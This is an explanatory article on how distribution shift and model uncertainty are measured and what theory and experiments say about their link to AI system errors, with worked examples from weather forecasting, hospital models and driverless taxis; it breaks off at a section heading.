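# Distribution shift and model uncertainty as measures of AI system risk

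## Distribution shift, model uncertainty and how each is scored

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Model uncertainty is a model's lack of confidence in its own output. Engineers can measure either one during use, before anyone knows whether the output is right, so both serve as warning signs for systems that steer cars, read scans or forecast storms. An *out-of-distribution (OOD) score* measures distribution shift by how far an input lies from the training data. An *uncertainty score* measures model uncertainty, using either the probabilities the model assigns to its answers or how much repeated or rival predictions differ. People commonly take a high score on either measure to mean that a failure is likely.

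The rainstorm that flooded Dubai in April 2024 is a good test of that assumption. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) examined how three AI weather models, GraphCast, AIFS and FuXi, forecast it. In the training data, which ran from 1979 to 2020, the heaviest twelve-hour rainfall around Dubai was 33 mm. On 16 April 2024 it was 60 mm, averaged over a 100 km by 100 km square. Five days ahead, GraphCast and AIFS both forecast the storm well, with peaks above 50 mm. FuXi's forecast was poor because its peak stayed below 33 mm, although it had the time and place about right.

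Sun and colleagues attribute the success to the training data, which included many storms of the same type, and of equal or greater strength, in other parts of the Northern Hemisphere. The models seem to have applied what they learned from those storms to Dubai. The evidence comes from fine-tuning and from tracing which regions of the input affect the forecast. The researchers did not retrain the models from scratch without those storms, which would have been a cleaner but very expensive test. The event was far outside the training data for Dubai, but within the range of the data for the hemisphere as a whole.

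Wider tests of AI weather models also give mixed results. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, collected about 249,000 local heat, cold and wind records from 2020, each beyond anything in the training data for that place and month. The errors of GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the old record, so error did rise with distance from the training data, on average. The errors of the European weather centre's physics-based model stayed much steadier. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) covers 178 tropical cyclones and newer models that forecast a range of outcomes instead of a single one. The AI models in operational use outperformed the European centre's physics-based ensemble by a larger relative margin near cyclones than across the globe.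 The two results are compatible because a cyclone can be extreme without breaking a record.

### Kinds of shift

A supervised model learns from pairs of an input x (a photograph, a patient's blood values) and a label y (cat, sepsis). These pairs have distribution p(x, y) in training and q(x, y) in use. Distribution shift means that q differs from p. A joint distribution can be factored as p(x) · p(y | x) or as p(y) · p(x | y), and *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) obtains the three usual kinds of shift by keeping one factor fixed while the other changes.

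In *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs changes but the relationship between inputs and labels does not: q(x) ≠ p(x), while q(y | x) = p(y | x). The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of a classifier that is trained to distinguish cats from dogs in photographs and then applied to cartoons, where the correct label for a cartoon cat is still "cat".

In *label shift*, also known as prior-probability shift, the classes become more or less common while each class looks the same as before, so q(y) ≠ p(y) but q(x | y) = p(x | y). Diseases cause symptoms, so an epidemic changes how many patients have the disease without changing its symptoms. Each patient may look ordinary, but the probability of disease given the same symptoms changes. For example, if a test catches 90% of the sick and wrongly flags 10% of the healthy, a flagged patient has about an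 8% chance of being sick when 1% of patients are sick, and a 50% chance when 10% are.

In *concept shift*, the meaning of the label changes, so q(y | x) ≠ p(y | x). In the strict version, the distribution of inputs stays the same. *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives as examples the names Americans use for soft drinks, which vary by region, and the diagnostic criteria for mental illness, which psychiatrists revise. It also describes an extreme case in which the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped while the pictures stay the same. A distance between input distributions could not detect that change.

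Real shifts are seldom of only one kind. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* gives a revised screening routine as a cause of covariate shift, because it makes some laboratory values rarer and others more common. Its example of concept shift is the COVID-19 pandemic, which disrupted models that predict how many beds a hospital will fill. People with mild illnesses stayed away, and admissions shifted towards higher-risk patients. But this also changed the mix of patients, so the example includes covariate shift too.

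None of these definitions involves performance. A *harmful shift* is one that lowers performance, and many shifts do. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* reports that the best skin-lesion classifier in a 2019 international challenge had a balanced accuracy of 82.0% on images like those of a familiar benchmark, but 58.8% on images closer to the variety seen in real clinics. Balanced accuracy is the share of correct answers for each diagnosis, averaged over the diagnoses.

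Other changes have no measurable effect. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, studied a model that predicts death in hospital within two weeks, using records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. In 2015, two of the hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test, a blood test for heart damage, and the researchers' monitoring detected no shift. At another hospital, the monitoring detected a change in the number of BNP and D-dimer tests (blood markers for heart failure and clots), and the model got worse at ranking patients by risk in several groups, including people with respiratory disease.

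Whether a shift counts as harmful can also depend on the measure. When Subasri and colleagues moved a model from community to academic hospitals, one standard measure of performance on younger patients rose by 0.07 and another fell by 0.26.

### Unfamiliar, unsure, wrong, harmful

Unfamiliar inputs, model uncertainty, wrong outputs and harmful outcomes often occur together, but each can occur without the other three.

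Suppose the classifier trained only on photographs labels a cartoon cat correctly with 99% confidence. The input is unfamiliar, but the model is neither uncertain nor wrong. Suppose also that a digit classifier trained on plenty of sloppy handwriting assigns a 55% probability to 4 when a digit looks halfway between a 4 and a 9, and the writer meant a 4. This model is correct but uncertain, even though the input is ordinary.

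A model can give a wrong output without distribution shift, model uncertainty or harm. *Detecting and Mitigating Test-time Failure Risks via Model-agnostic Uncertainty Learning* (Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum, 2021) shows two handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard benchmark, that a neural network misread with high confidence. The digits belong to the same collection as the training images, and misreading them harms nobody. Harm can also occur without the other three. For example, a hospital model might correctly and confidently flag an ordinary case of sepsis, but the alert goes to a ward where no nurse is free to answer it.

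In the San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025, model uncertainty contributed to harm without a wrong output. According to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop but occasionally ask a remote human to confirm. The company said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully that day. It also said that confirmation requests spiked, replies were slow, and the delays added to the congestion. Asking a person is the usual remedy for an unsure model, but by Waymo's account it contributed to the harm here. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) quotes a text message in which the mayor told Waymo's chief executive that one of its cars was blocking a fire truck on its way to a fire. Neither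 article establishes that this car was waiting for a confirmation.

An out-of-distribution (OOD) score measures how unfamiliar an input is, and an uncertainty score measures how uncertain the model's prediction is. Neither measures error directly, let alone harm, which also depends on how severe the consequences of an error are.

### Distance scores

Distance between raw inputs is of little use. Move a photograph sideways by one column of pixels and thousands of values change while the picture stays the same. Engineers therefore measure distance inside the network. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *An Exploratory Study of AI System Risk Assessment*, set out a procedure that most distance scores share:

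1. Choose a layer of the trained network, as a rule a late one, where the values (the *features*) have more to do with the content of the input than with single pixels.
2. Run all the training inputs through the network and store the list of features, or feature vector, that the layer produces for each.
3. Run the new input through the network and take its feature vector from the same layer.
4. Measure how far the new vector lies from the stored ones.

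The result is the OOD score, and engineers choose a threshold to separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. If they set it so that 95% of new but familiar inputs pass, one familiar input in twenty will raise a false alarm. Wang and colleagues preferred this family of scores because every neural network has internal features, whether it classifies images, predicts a steering angle or tracks pedestrians, whereas many other OOD scores need class probabilities.

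The methods differ in how they measure distance. The *Mahalanobis distance* summarises the stored vectors by their mean μ and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies and how the features move together. For a new vector z it is

d(z) = √[ (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ) ].

If two features each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9, then when one is high the other nearly always is too. For a point (a, b), the formula reduces to d² = (a² + b² − 1.8ab) / 0.19. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are equally far from the mean in ordinary distance, about 2.8. For (2, 2), the formula gives d² = 0.8 / 0.19 ≈ 4.2, so d ≈ 2.1. For (2, −2), it gives d² = 15.2 / 0.19 = 80, so d ≈ 8.9. The second distance is much larger because the training data almost never combine a 2 with a −2, although plenty of inputs contain one or the other.

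The Dubai storm was unusual in a similar way. Sun and colleagues found that the southerly wind and the humidity were each high for the region but within the range of the training data. Together, they carried more moisture north than any weather there in the training period.

A raw Mahalanobis distance means little until it is compared with the distances of training inputs. In a layer with 512 features, a training input is typically about √512 ≈ 23 from the mean, so a distance of 23 is ordinary there but would be enormous with two features. The method also assumes that the training data form a single cluster. Suppose the only feature is −3 for every cat and +3 for every dog, with equal numbers of each. The mean is 0, so a new input at 0 has a Mahalanobis distance of zero and is scored as most typical, although no training input is near it. For classifiers, the usual fix is to fit a separate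 mean for each class and use the distance to the closest one.

*Kernel density estimation* does without the single cloud. It places a small bell curve on every stored vector and averages their heights at the new point, which gives an estimate of how densely the training data fill that spot:

f(z) = (1/n) Σᵢ K(z − zᵢ),

where K is the bell curve and the zᵢ are the n stored vectors. The score is −log f(z), high where the data are thin. With cats at −3, dogs at +3 and bell curves of width 1, the density at 3 is about 0.20 and at 0 about 0.004, some 45 times lower. So the input at 0 now counts as strange. The price is a new choice, the width of the curves. If they are very narrow, almost any new input looks strange, and if they are very wide the two groups melt into one.

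The *nearest-neighbour* score is simpler still. It is the distance from the new vector to the closest stored one, or to the tenth closest to reduce the effect of stray training examples. In the same illustration, an input at 0 is 3 away from its nearest neighbour and an input at 3.2 is only 0.2 away. Lahoti and colleagues describe a related method, the Trust Score, which also uses the model's answer. It divides the distance to the nearest dense group of training examples of any *other* class by the distance to the nearest dense group of the predicted class. An input 6 units from the nearest dogs and 2 from the nearest cats, labelled "cat", gets a Trust Score of 3. If the model had labelled it "dog", the score would be one third, a sign that the answer may be wrong, since the input is closer to the cats. Lahoti and colleagues object that the result depends heavily on the choice of distance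 measure, and that the method can perform worse with very many features.

All of these scores describe where an input lies relative to the training distribution, but Wang and colleagues stress that a system can still go wrong on inputs well inside it.

### Uncertainty scores

A classifier's last layer produces one raw number per class, its *logit*, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one: pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ), where sᵢ is the logit of class i. The simplest uncertainty score to compute is one minus the highest of these probabilities, which needs no extra computation. If the network's highest probability is 0.9, for "cat", the score is 0.1. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026), a survey of the field, treats this score as the standard baseline for other methods to beat.

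The weakness of softmax confidence is that it depends only on the gaps between logits. Logits of 2 and 0 give a top probability of 0.88. If an input farther from the training data makes the features three times as large, in the same proportions, the logits can become 6 and 0, which raises the probability to 0.998. Lahoti and colleagues show an example from a collection of clothing images, where the network misclassified a shirt with a confidence of 0.94 even though shirts of that kind hardly appear in the training data.

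*Entropy* uses all the predicted probabilities, not only the highest: H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, in bits. A 50/50 split between two classes has an entropy of 1 bit, a 90/10 split about 0.47, and full certainty 0. Entropy and the highest probability always rank inputs by uncertainty in the same order when there are two classes, but the rankings can differ when there are three. For example, the predictions (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) have the same highest probability, but their entropies are 0.97 and 1.37 bits because the second splits the remaining probability between two classes instead of assigning it all to one.

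Both of these scores use one run of one network. Other scores measure how much several predictions for the same input differ. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random share of the network's units at each step, so that the network does not depend on any one of them. Engineers normally turn it off when training ends. *Monte Carlo dropout* leaves it on and runs the same input through the network T times, which produces T slightly different outputs. The *variation ratio* is the share of runs whose output differs from the most common one. If seven of ten runs give "cat" and three give "dog", the ratio is 1 − 7/10 = 0.3.

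That formula requires answers that can match exactly, and two predicted steering angles almost never do. Wang and colleagues therefore replaced matching with a distance between outputs. Their extended variation ratio (VR) is one minus the average similarity between each run and every other run. Their second score, VRO, is one minus the average similarity between each run and the network's ordinary prediction, made with dropout off. If equal answers have a similarity of 1, different answers have a similarity of 0 and no extra weighting is used, the 7–3 split gives a VR of 0.47, since 21 of the 45 possible pairs of runs disagree. VRO is 0.3 if the ordinary prediction is "cat" and 0.7 if it is "dog". The same ten runs can therefore score 0.3, 0.47 or 0.7 under some version of the name "variation ratio", so readers need to know which formula each study used before comparing their figures.

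An *ensemble* trains several networks on the same task from different random starting points and compares their answers. Gillis and Trappenberg rate ensembles above Monte Carlo dropout both for spotting unfamiliar inputs and for calibration. They attribute the difference to variety, because dropout runs are variants of one solution, while separately trained networks reach different solutions and so can disagree more on an input that none of them has learned about. The ratings have only three levels, from low to high, and combine studies that used different data and network designs. An ensemble of five also takes five times as much computation to train and run as a single network, with diminishing returns beyond five, according to the survey. Retraining may be impossible for a finished system from someone else, which is why Wang and colleagues chose dropout.

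### Noise in the data and lack of knowledge

A model's prediction can be uncertain for two reasons. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from noise in the data. For example, a handwritten digit that could be a 4 or a 9 would stay ambiguous even after training on a million more digits. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more data can in principle remove it. Lahoti and colleagues therefore recommend that the system be able to withhold an answer where classes overlap, and that someone collect more data where training examples are sparse. They also identify another source of error, a model too simple for its task, such as one that draws a straight boundary between classes separated by a curve, which requires a different model.

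Several predictions for the same input make it possible to estimate the two parts. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) gives the standard recipe:

- total uncertainty = the entropy of the average prediction;
- aleatoric uncertainty = the average of the entropies of the single predictions;
- epistemic uncertainty = the total minus the aleatoric part.

Suppose both networks in a two-network ensemble answer 50/50 between cat and dog. The average is 50/50, with an entropy of 1 bit. Each network's own entropy is also 1 bit, so the aleatoric part is 1 bit and the epistemic part is 0. In a second ensemble, one network answers 100/0 and the other 0/100. The average is again 50/50, with an entropy of 1 bit, but each network's own entropy is 0, so the aleatoric part is 0 and the epistemic part is 1 bit. The averaged probabilities alone cannot distinguish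 the two ensembles. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026) shows more generally that if every candidate answer to an input assigns it one definite class, all the uncertainty about that input is epistemic.

The epistemic part of this recipe is the *mutual information* between the label and the choice of network. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) gathers objections to this measure from earlier work, one of which is that mutual information is not highest under complete ignorance. A natural way to represent complete ignorance is a very large ensemble whose members spread evenly over every possible probability of "cat" from 0 to 1. Its total uncertainty is 1 bit and the average entropy of its members is about 0.72 bits, so the epistemic part is only about 0.28 bits, compared with 1 bit for the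 two flatly opposed networks.

*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* gives an alternative that uses variances and is computed separately for each class. The epistemic part is the variance of the members' probabilities p for that class, and the aleatoric part is the average of p(1 − p) over the members. For the two small ensembles, it splits the uncertainty the same way as the entropy version. It gives 0.25 aleatoric and 0 epistemic when both members answer 50/50, and 0 aleatoric and 0.25 epistemic when they contradict each other.

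There are also doubts about what the numbers mean when they come from a real network. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* cites studies in which the two parts rise and fall together, so that neither isolates its supposed cause. It also cites findings that the epistemic part can shrink as networks get larger even though the gaps in the training data remain, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to use it to detect unfamiliar inputs. Gillis and Trappenberg add that the split is a modelling convention, not a property of the data. For example, a coin toss is pure noise to a model whose only input is which coin was tossed, but if the model also receives the coin's speed and spin, much of the same uncertainty becomes ignorance of the physics.

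*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) argues that rival measures can disagree and all be legitimate because each follows from a different choice of loss, the rule for how heavily to penalize a wrong prediction. The entropy version follows from the logarithmic loss. On this view, it makes little sense to ask which measure is correct before specifying which errors matter.

### Calibration

*Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and the frequency of correct answers. A calibrated model is right on 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. If half of a model's predictions have 90% confidence and 80% of them are right, and the other half have 60% confidence and 60% of them are right, the ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5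 × 0 = 0.05. The result depends somewhat on the choice of bins.

The usual fix for a badly calibrated network is *temperature scaling*, which divides all logits by one number, chosen on held-out data, before applying softmax. Gillis and Trappenberg call it a strong baseline that requires almost no extra work, but they warn that it corrects confidence only for familiar data, and that a calibrated model can still be confidently wrong after a shift.

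Calibration also doesn't measure how well a model's confidence separates correct predictions from errors. A model that is right 70% of the time and reports a confidence of 0.7 on every input is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for picking out the errors. Lahoti and colleagues argue that calibrating a model cannot help with this, because calibration rescales the scores without changing their order. This is true for two classes. With more classes, temperature scaling can reorder some inputs, since the top probability depends on the logits of all the classes, but the method is not designed to improve the order.

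### Yardsticks for a score

*Failure detection* is the task of ranking individual predictions so that the wrong ones receive the worst scores. The most common measure is the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has a worse score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose two wrong predictions have uncertainty scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three right ones have 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The wrong prediction has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of a wrong and a right prediction, so the AUROC is 5/6 ≈ 0.83.

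Researchers also use AUROC for OOD detection, but there it measures how well a score separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. A score might separate photographs from cartoons almost perfectly, but if the classifier is equally accurate on both, that separation doesn't help identify its mistakes. An AUROC of 0.95 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which two groups are being compared.

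Many systems make errors that vary in size, such as a steering angle that is off by two degrees or by twenty, and the natural measure for these is a *rank correlation*. The most common is Spearman's, which ranks the cases by score and again by error, then compares the two rankings: ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a case's two ranks and n is the number of cases. If five road scenes have score ranks 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and error ranks 1, 2, 3, 5, 4, then ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. A value of 0 means the two rankings are uncorrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

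The correlation between scores and errors can depend on whether a study measures it across single inputs or across dataset averages, such as one each for clear weather, fog and snow. The averages may correlate perfectly because both score and error are worse in snow, even if the score doesn't distinguish bad predictions from good ones among the snowy scenes.

The measure closest to practice is the *error rate after rejection*, where rejection means withholding the system's output on the worst-scored inputs or passing those inputs to a person. Suppose a system makes 100 predictions, 10 of them wrong, and the 20 with the worst scores are rejected. If those 20 include 8 of the errors, the remaining 80 predictions contain 2 errors, and the error rate falls from 10% to 2.5%. Rejecting 20 at random would on average remove 2 errors and leave the rate at 10%.

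Repeating the calculation for every share of rejected inputs gives the *risk–coverage curve*. Coverage is the fraction of inputs the system still answers. "Risk" here usually means the error rate among those answers, regardless of how bad each error is. The curves of two scores can cross, so that one score is better when people can take over only 5% of the cases and the other is better when they can take over half.

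## What mathematics allows the scores to prove

Theory can link distribution shift to error, but mostly for average error over a dataset rather than error on a single input. Every such result either assumes something about the labels or includes a term that can't be computed without them.

### A ceiling on error

The standard result comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It concerns a class of two-way classifiers, such as all linear ones, and any model h in that class. If p is the training distribution and q the distribution in use, then, leaving aside a correction for finite samples,

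ε_q(h) ≤ ε_p(h) + ½ d(p, q) + λ.

Here ε_q(h) is the model's error rate in use. The first term on the right, ε_p(h), is its error rate on data like the training data, and engineers can estimate it from held-out labelled examples.

The second term measures how well this class of models can distinguish the training inputs from the new inputs. Any two models in the class disagree on some fraction of the training inputs and some fraction of the new inputs. The divergence d is twice the largest difference between these two fractions across all pairs of models, so ½d lies between 0 and 1. Measuring d requires no labels because it compares models only with each other.

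The last term, λ, is the lowest joint error, which is the smallest sum of error rates on p and q that any single model in the class achieves. That model is h\*.

The bound follows from adding three inequalities. In use, h's error rate is at most h\*'s error rate plus the rate at which the two disagree. Their disagreement rate is at most ½d higher in use than on training data. On training data, they disagree only when at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their error rates.

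To estimate the divergence, Ben-David and colleagues train a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones. If it misclassifies 20% of each, a simpler version of the divergence is 2 × (1 − 0.2 − 0.2) = 1.2, half of which is 0.6. This procedure gives a lower bound on d, but guaranteeing a maximum error requires an upper bound, which is computationally intractable for linear classifiers. In practice, even the label-free term is therefore only an approximation.

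No such procedure exists for λ, because it includes an error rate on q, which can only be measured with labels from q. As Ben-David and colleagues point out, anyone with enough of those labels to estimate λ accurately would not need to rely on a model from elsewhere. In their experiment classifying Amazon reviews as positive or negative, they assumed λ was negligible. That is plausible, since "excellent" is praise whether the product is a book or a blender, but it is a judgement about language rather than a measurement.

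The experiment also shows how an upper bound on error differs from a prediction of it. Classifiers trained on more distant product types made more errors on clothing reviews, so distance was informative. But for books and DVDs, the estimated distance alone was well above ½, the error rate of random guessing on a two-way question. A bound that high is correct but rules out almost nothing. Even a low bound doesn't show how far below it the error is, or whether the error has risen at all.

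### Equal shifts with opposite effects

Suppose a model is right on 98% of easy cases and 60% of hard ones, and that a shift changes only how common each kind is. The training data are 70% easy and 30% hard, so accuracy starts at 0.7 × 98% + 0.3 × 60% = 86.6%.

| Easy / hard | Accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 70 / 30 (training) | 86.6% | – |
| 40 / 60 | 75.2% | −11.4 points |
| 100 / 0 | 98.0% | +11.4 points |

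Both shifts move 30% of the cases from one group to the other, so any distance built from absolute differences in probability, including d, is the same for both. If the class contains two models that agree on every easy case and disagree on every hard one, ½d is 0.3, and the ceiling on error is 13.4% + 30% + λ, or at least 43.4%, for both shifts. The true error rates are 24.8% and 2%. Only λ could distinguish the two shifts, and calculating it requires labels.

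A different distance can even give the harmful shift the lower score. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure based on ratios of probabilities, is about 0.19 for the shift that lowers accuracy and 0.36 for the one that raises it.

The advantage of an average of per-input scores over a distance is that it can go down as well as up. If hard cases receive worse scores than easy ones, the average worsens when a shift makes hard cases more common and improves when a shift makes them rarer. But the mathematics doesn't guarantee that hard cases receive worse scores. That depends on the model and the data, and only experiments can show whether it's true.

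### What inputs alone cannot reveal

Concept shift is harder still, because uncertainty scores and distances both depend only on the input and the trained networks, not on the true label. In the earlier example of swapped "cat" and "dog" labels, the pictures are the same, so both measures stay the same while the classifier's accuracy falls from 95% to 5%.

The Ben-David bound still holds in this case, but only because of λ. A model that errs on a share e of the old data errs on 1 − e of the new data, so every model has a joint error of exactly 1. λ is therefore 1, and the bound's upper limit on error in the new data is at least 100%.

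Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) generalize this in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. They assume that someone knows exactly the training distribution, including labels, and the distribution of the new inputs. Without restrictions on the classifier, that person can determine its accuracy on the new inputs if and only if this knowledge, together with assumptions about the shift, leaves only one possible relationship q(y | x) between the new inputs and their labels.

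The proof of the "only if" part constructs a classifier. Suppose two possible relationships give different probabilities of class 1 for some inputs. Let the classifier answer 0 wherever the first relationship makes class 1 more probable than the second does, and 1 wherever it makes class 1 less probable. Its error rate is then strictly higher under the first relationship. The available data are identical in both cases, so no method can return the right error rate for both. An estimate can still be right, since a particular classifier may happen to have the same error rate either way, but any method that works does so because of an assumption, stated or not. Garg and colleagues accept that this applies to average thresholded confidence, the practical method they propose in the same paper.

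Even knowing that a shift is either label shift or covariate shift is not enough to determine a model's error rate from its inputs. Suppose a model calls a patient sick whenever the medical test from the previous section flags them. The test catches 90% of the sick and wrongly flags 10% of the healthy. When 10% of patients are sick, the test flags 18% of them, and the model is wrong 10% of the time. Now the share of flagged patients rises to 50%. One explanation is an epidemic, which is label shift. Half the patients are then sick, and the error rate is still 10%. Another is that other clinics have started sending patients who test positive, which is covariate shift if a flagged patient is as likely to be sick as before. Half of the flagged patients are then healthy, and the error rate is about 26%. The inputs are the same under both explanations. Garg and colleagues prove the same point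 for two overlapping bell curves, where the two error rates differ for every classifier.

A related body of theory concerns whether a system can learn to recognise unfamiliar inputs, regardless of whether it gets them wrong. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, a prize-winning 2022 paper, Fang, Li and colleagues study inputs from classes that were absent in training. A task is "learnable" if a method can, with high probability, come as close as desired to the best achievable result, given enough training data. For ordinary classification, theorems of this kind hold whatever the distribution of the data. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, the extended version published in 2024, shows that out-of-distribution (OOD) detection has no such general guarantee and is learnable only when the possible distributions and the available models meet special conditions.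 OOD detection is harder because the training data contain no examples of the inputs the detector must catch, and those inputs vary enormously. A classifier trained on cats and dogs, for example, might be given foxes, cartoons or a blank frame.

Researchers dispute how far these theorems apply in practice. Fang, Li and Liu (2024) note that some of the conditions behind their impossibility results may not hold in practice. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, find the earlier results too pessimistic. They distinguish uniform learnability, where one amount of training data must be enough for every case, from non-uniform learnability, where the amount can depend on the case. Several negative results become positive under the weaker, non-uniform requirement. But a user who doesn't know which case applies still can't tell how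 much data is enough.

### Reweighting

Under covariate shift, labels from the training distribution can stand in for the missing ones. Each held-out example counts in proportion to how much more common inputs like it have become:

ε_q(f) = average over training-like examples of [ q(x)/p(x) × (1 if f is wrong, 0 if right) ].

In the easy-and-hard illustration, when the mix shifts from 70/30 to 40/60, each easy case gets a weight of 0.4/0.7 ≈ 0.57 and each hard case a weight of 0.6/0.3 = 2. The estimated error is 0.7 × 0.57 × 2% + 0.3 × 2 × 40% = 24.8%, which is exactly the true error on the new mix. Under label shift, the weights are ratios of class frequencies, q(y)/p(y), and statisticians can estimate them from unlabelled data if the classes look different enough from one another.

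The covariate-shift formula depends on two assumptions. The first is that every kind of input that occurs in use also occurs in training, which users can partly check by comparing the two sets of inputs. The formula is least reliable for the inputs with the highest OOD scores, because their p(x) is close to zero. For example, if a kind of case makes up 0.1% of training data and 30% of use, its weight is 300. A held-out set of 10,000 examples would contain about ten such cases, and each mistake on one of them would add three percentage points to the estimated error rate.

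The second assumption is that labels relate to inputs as they did before. Nobody can check this assumption from inputs alone, as the example of the swapped cats and dogs shows.

### Disagreement between models

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, replace the worst pair of models in Ben-David's bound with the model in use and a second classifier, the *critic*. They train the critic to agree with the model on training-like inputs and to disagree with it as much as possible on new ones. The *disagreement discrepancy* is the rate at which the two models disagree on new inputs minus the rate at which they disagree on training-like inputs.

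The reasoning starts from an identity. A model's error is its disagreement with the true labels, so its error in use equals its old error plus its discrepancy with the truth. The truth is unknown, but nobody chose it to embarrass this model, whereas the researchers trained the critic to do just that. They therefore assume that the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as the truth's. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

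error in use ≤ old error + critic's discrepancy + √[ (n_p + 4n_q) ln(1/δ) / (2 n_p n_q) ],

where n_p and n_q are the numbers of old and new examples. Suppose the old error is 5%, the critic disagrees on 2% of old inputs and 22% of new ones, both samples contain 10,000 examples, and δ is 0.01. The ceiling is 5% + 20% + 3.4% = 28.4%. With only 68 new examples, the size of the smallest test sets in the study, the last term alone is at least 18 points.

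Rosenfeld and Garg tested the bound on 11 image datasets with many kinds of shift. With critics that used the model's logits, the bound held in 98.9% of the tests and differed from the true error by 15 percentage points on average. Average thresholded confidence was closer, at about 7 points, but it underestimated the true error in 70% of the tests.

The bound is still only an upper limit. In the easy-and-hard illustration, a flexible enough critic can disagree on all the hard cases after the harmful shift and on all the easy cases after the beneficial one. Its discrepancy is 30 points both times, and the upper limit is 43.4% for both shifts, before the correction for sample size.

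Users can foresee that the assumption may fail when a model has been deliberately trained to make old and new inputs look alike inside the network. The critic then has few differences to find, and the logit version held in only 75% of tests on such models. When labels are swapped, nobody could foresee the failure from the inputs. The critic finds no difference between old and new pictures, so the ceiling stays near the old error rate while the true error rises sharply.

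A strict check of the assumption requires labels from the new distribution, and a user who has those labels can measure the error directly. Using such labels, Rosenfeld and Garg could confirm the assumption for 25.7% of shifts with at least 500 test examples when critics used logits, and for 55.7% when they used the full features. For the remaining shifts, the evidence did not refute the assumption but was too weak to confirm it.

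### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* puts an interval around a prediction instead of estimating an error rate. In the simplest version, engineers run a trained model on, say, 99 labelled examples it has not seen and record the size of each error. For a 90% interval, they extend the range on each side of a new prediction by the 90th smallest error. If the examples and the new case are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of them is equally probable, the interval contains the true value with a probability of at least 90%. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. The guarantee holds however inaccurate the model is, but a poor model produces wide intervals.

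Here *coverage* means the share of intervals that contain the truth, not the share of inputs a system answers. The guarantee applies only to average coverage across all cases. If 70% of cases are easy and 30% are hard, 90% coverage could mean 99% on the easy cases and 69% on the hard ones. If the mix then changed to 40% easy and 60% hard, the same intervals would cover 81%. If every case were easy, they would cover 99%.

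*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on how much a shift can reduce coverage. For independent examples, the loss is at most the weighted average of 2t − t², where t is the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new distributions assign to the same event. In the illustration t is 0.3, so with equal weights coverage could fall by up to 51 points, to 39%. Actual coverage is 81% and 99%. Barber and colleagues also prove a tighter limit that compares only the sizes of the model's errors, but calculating those sizes requires the true values of the new data. They add that, without further assumptions, nobody can know in advance whether a shift will produce too little coverage or too much.

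Weighted conformal prediction gives more weight to examples that probably resemble the new case, such as recent ones when conditions drift. On records of Australian electricity use, the coverage of ordinary conformal intervals fell far below 90% for a long stretch, while that of weighted intervals stayed close to it. Weighting reduces the effective sample size and often widens the intervals. If every old example has zero weight, the guarantee holds perfectly, but only because the interval is infinite.

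Choosing the weights requires prior knowledge of how the world is changing, though a rough idea, such as "gradually", may be enough. Inputs alone can't confirm this idea, because it concerns inputs and labels together. But where true values arrive soon after predictions, users can count how many recent intervals contained them. Barber and colleagues describe work by Gibbs and Candès that uses this count to widen or narrow the next interval.

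## Experiments on whole systems with corrupted inputs

Most tests of OOD and uncertainty scores use a single model, but commercial systems contain many. Baidu's Apollo driving software, for example, combines more than 30 learned models with more than 10 conventional software components. An error in one component can spread to the next, or a later component can correct it before it reaches the output. A score calculated inside one component may therefore be a poor indicator of errors in the final output.

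Wang and colleagues tested the scores on complete systems, in more than 700 configurations that took over 5,000 hours on graphics processors. They call the study exploratory. Their most useful finding is that, in speech recognition, a module's strong reaction to unusual sound was a poor predictor of errors in the transcript.

### Four systems

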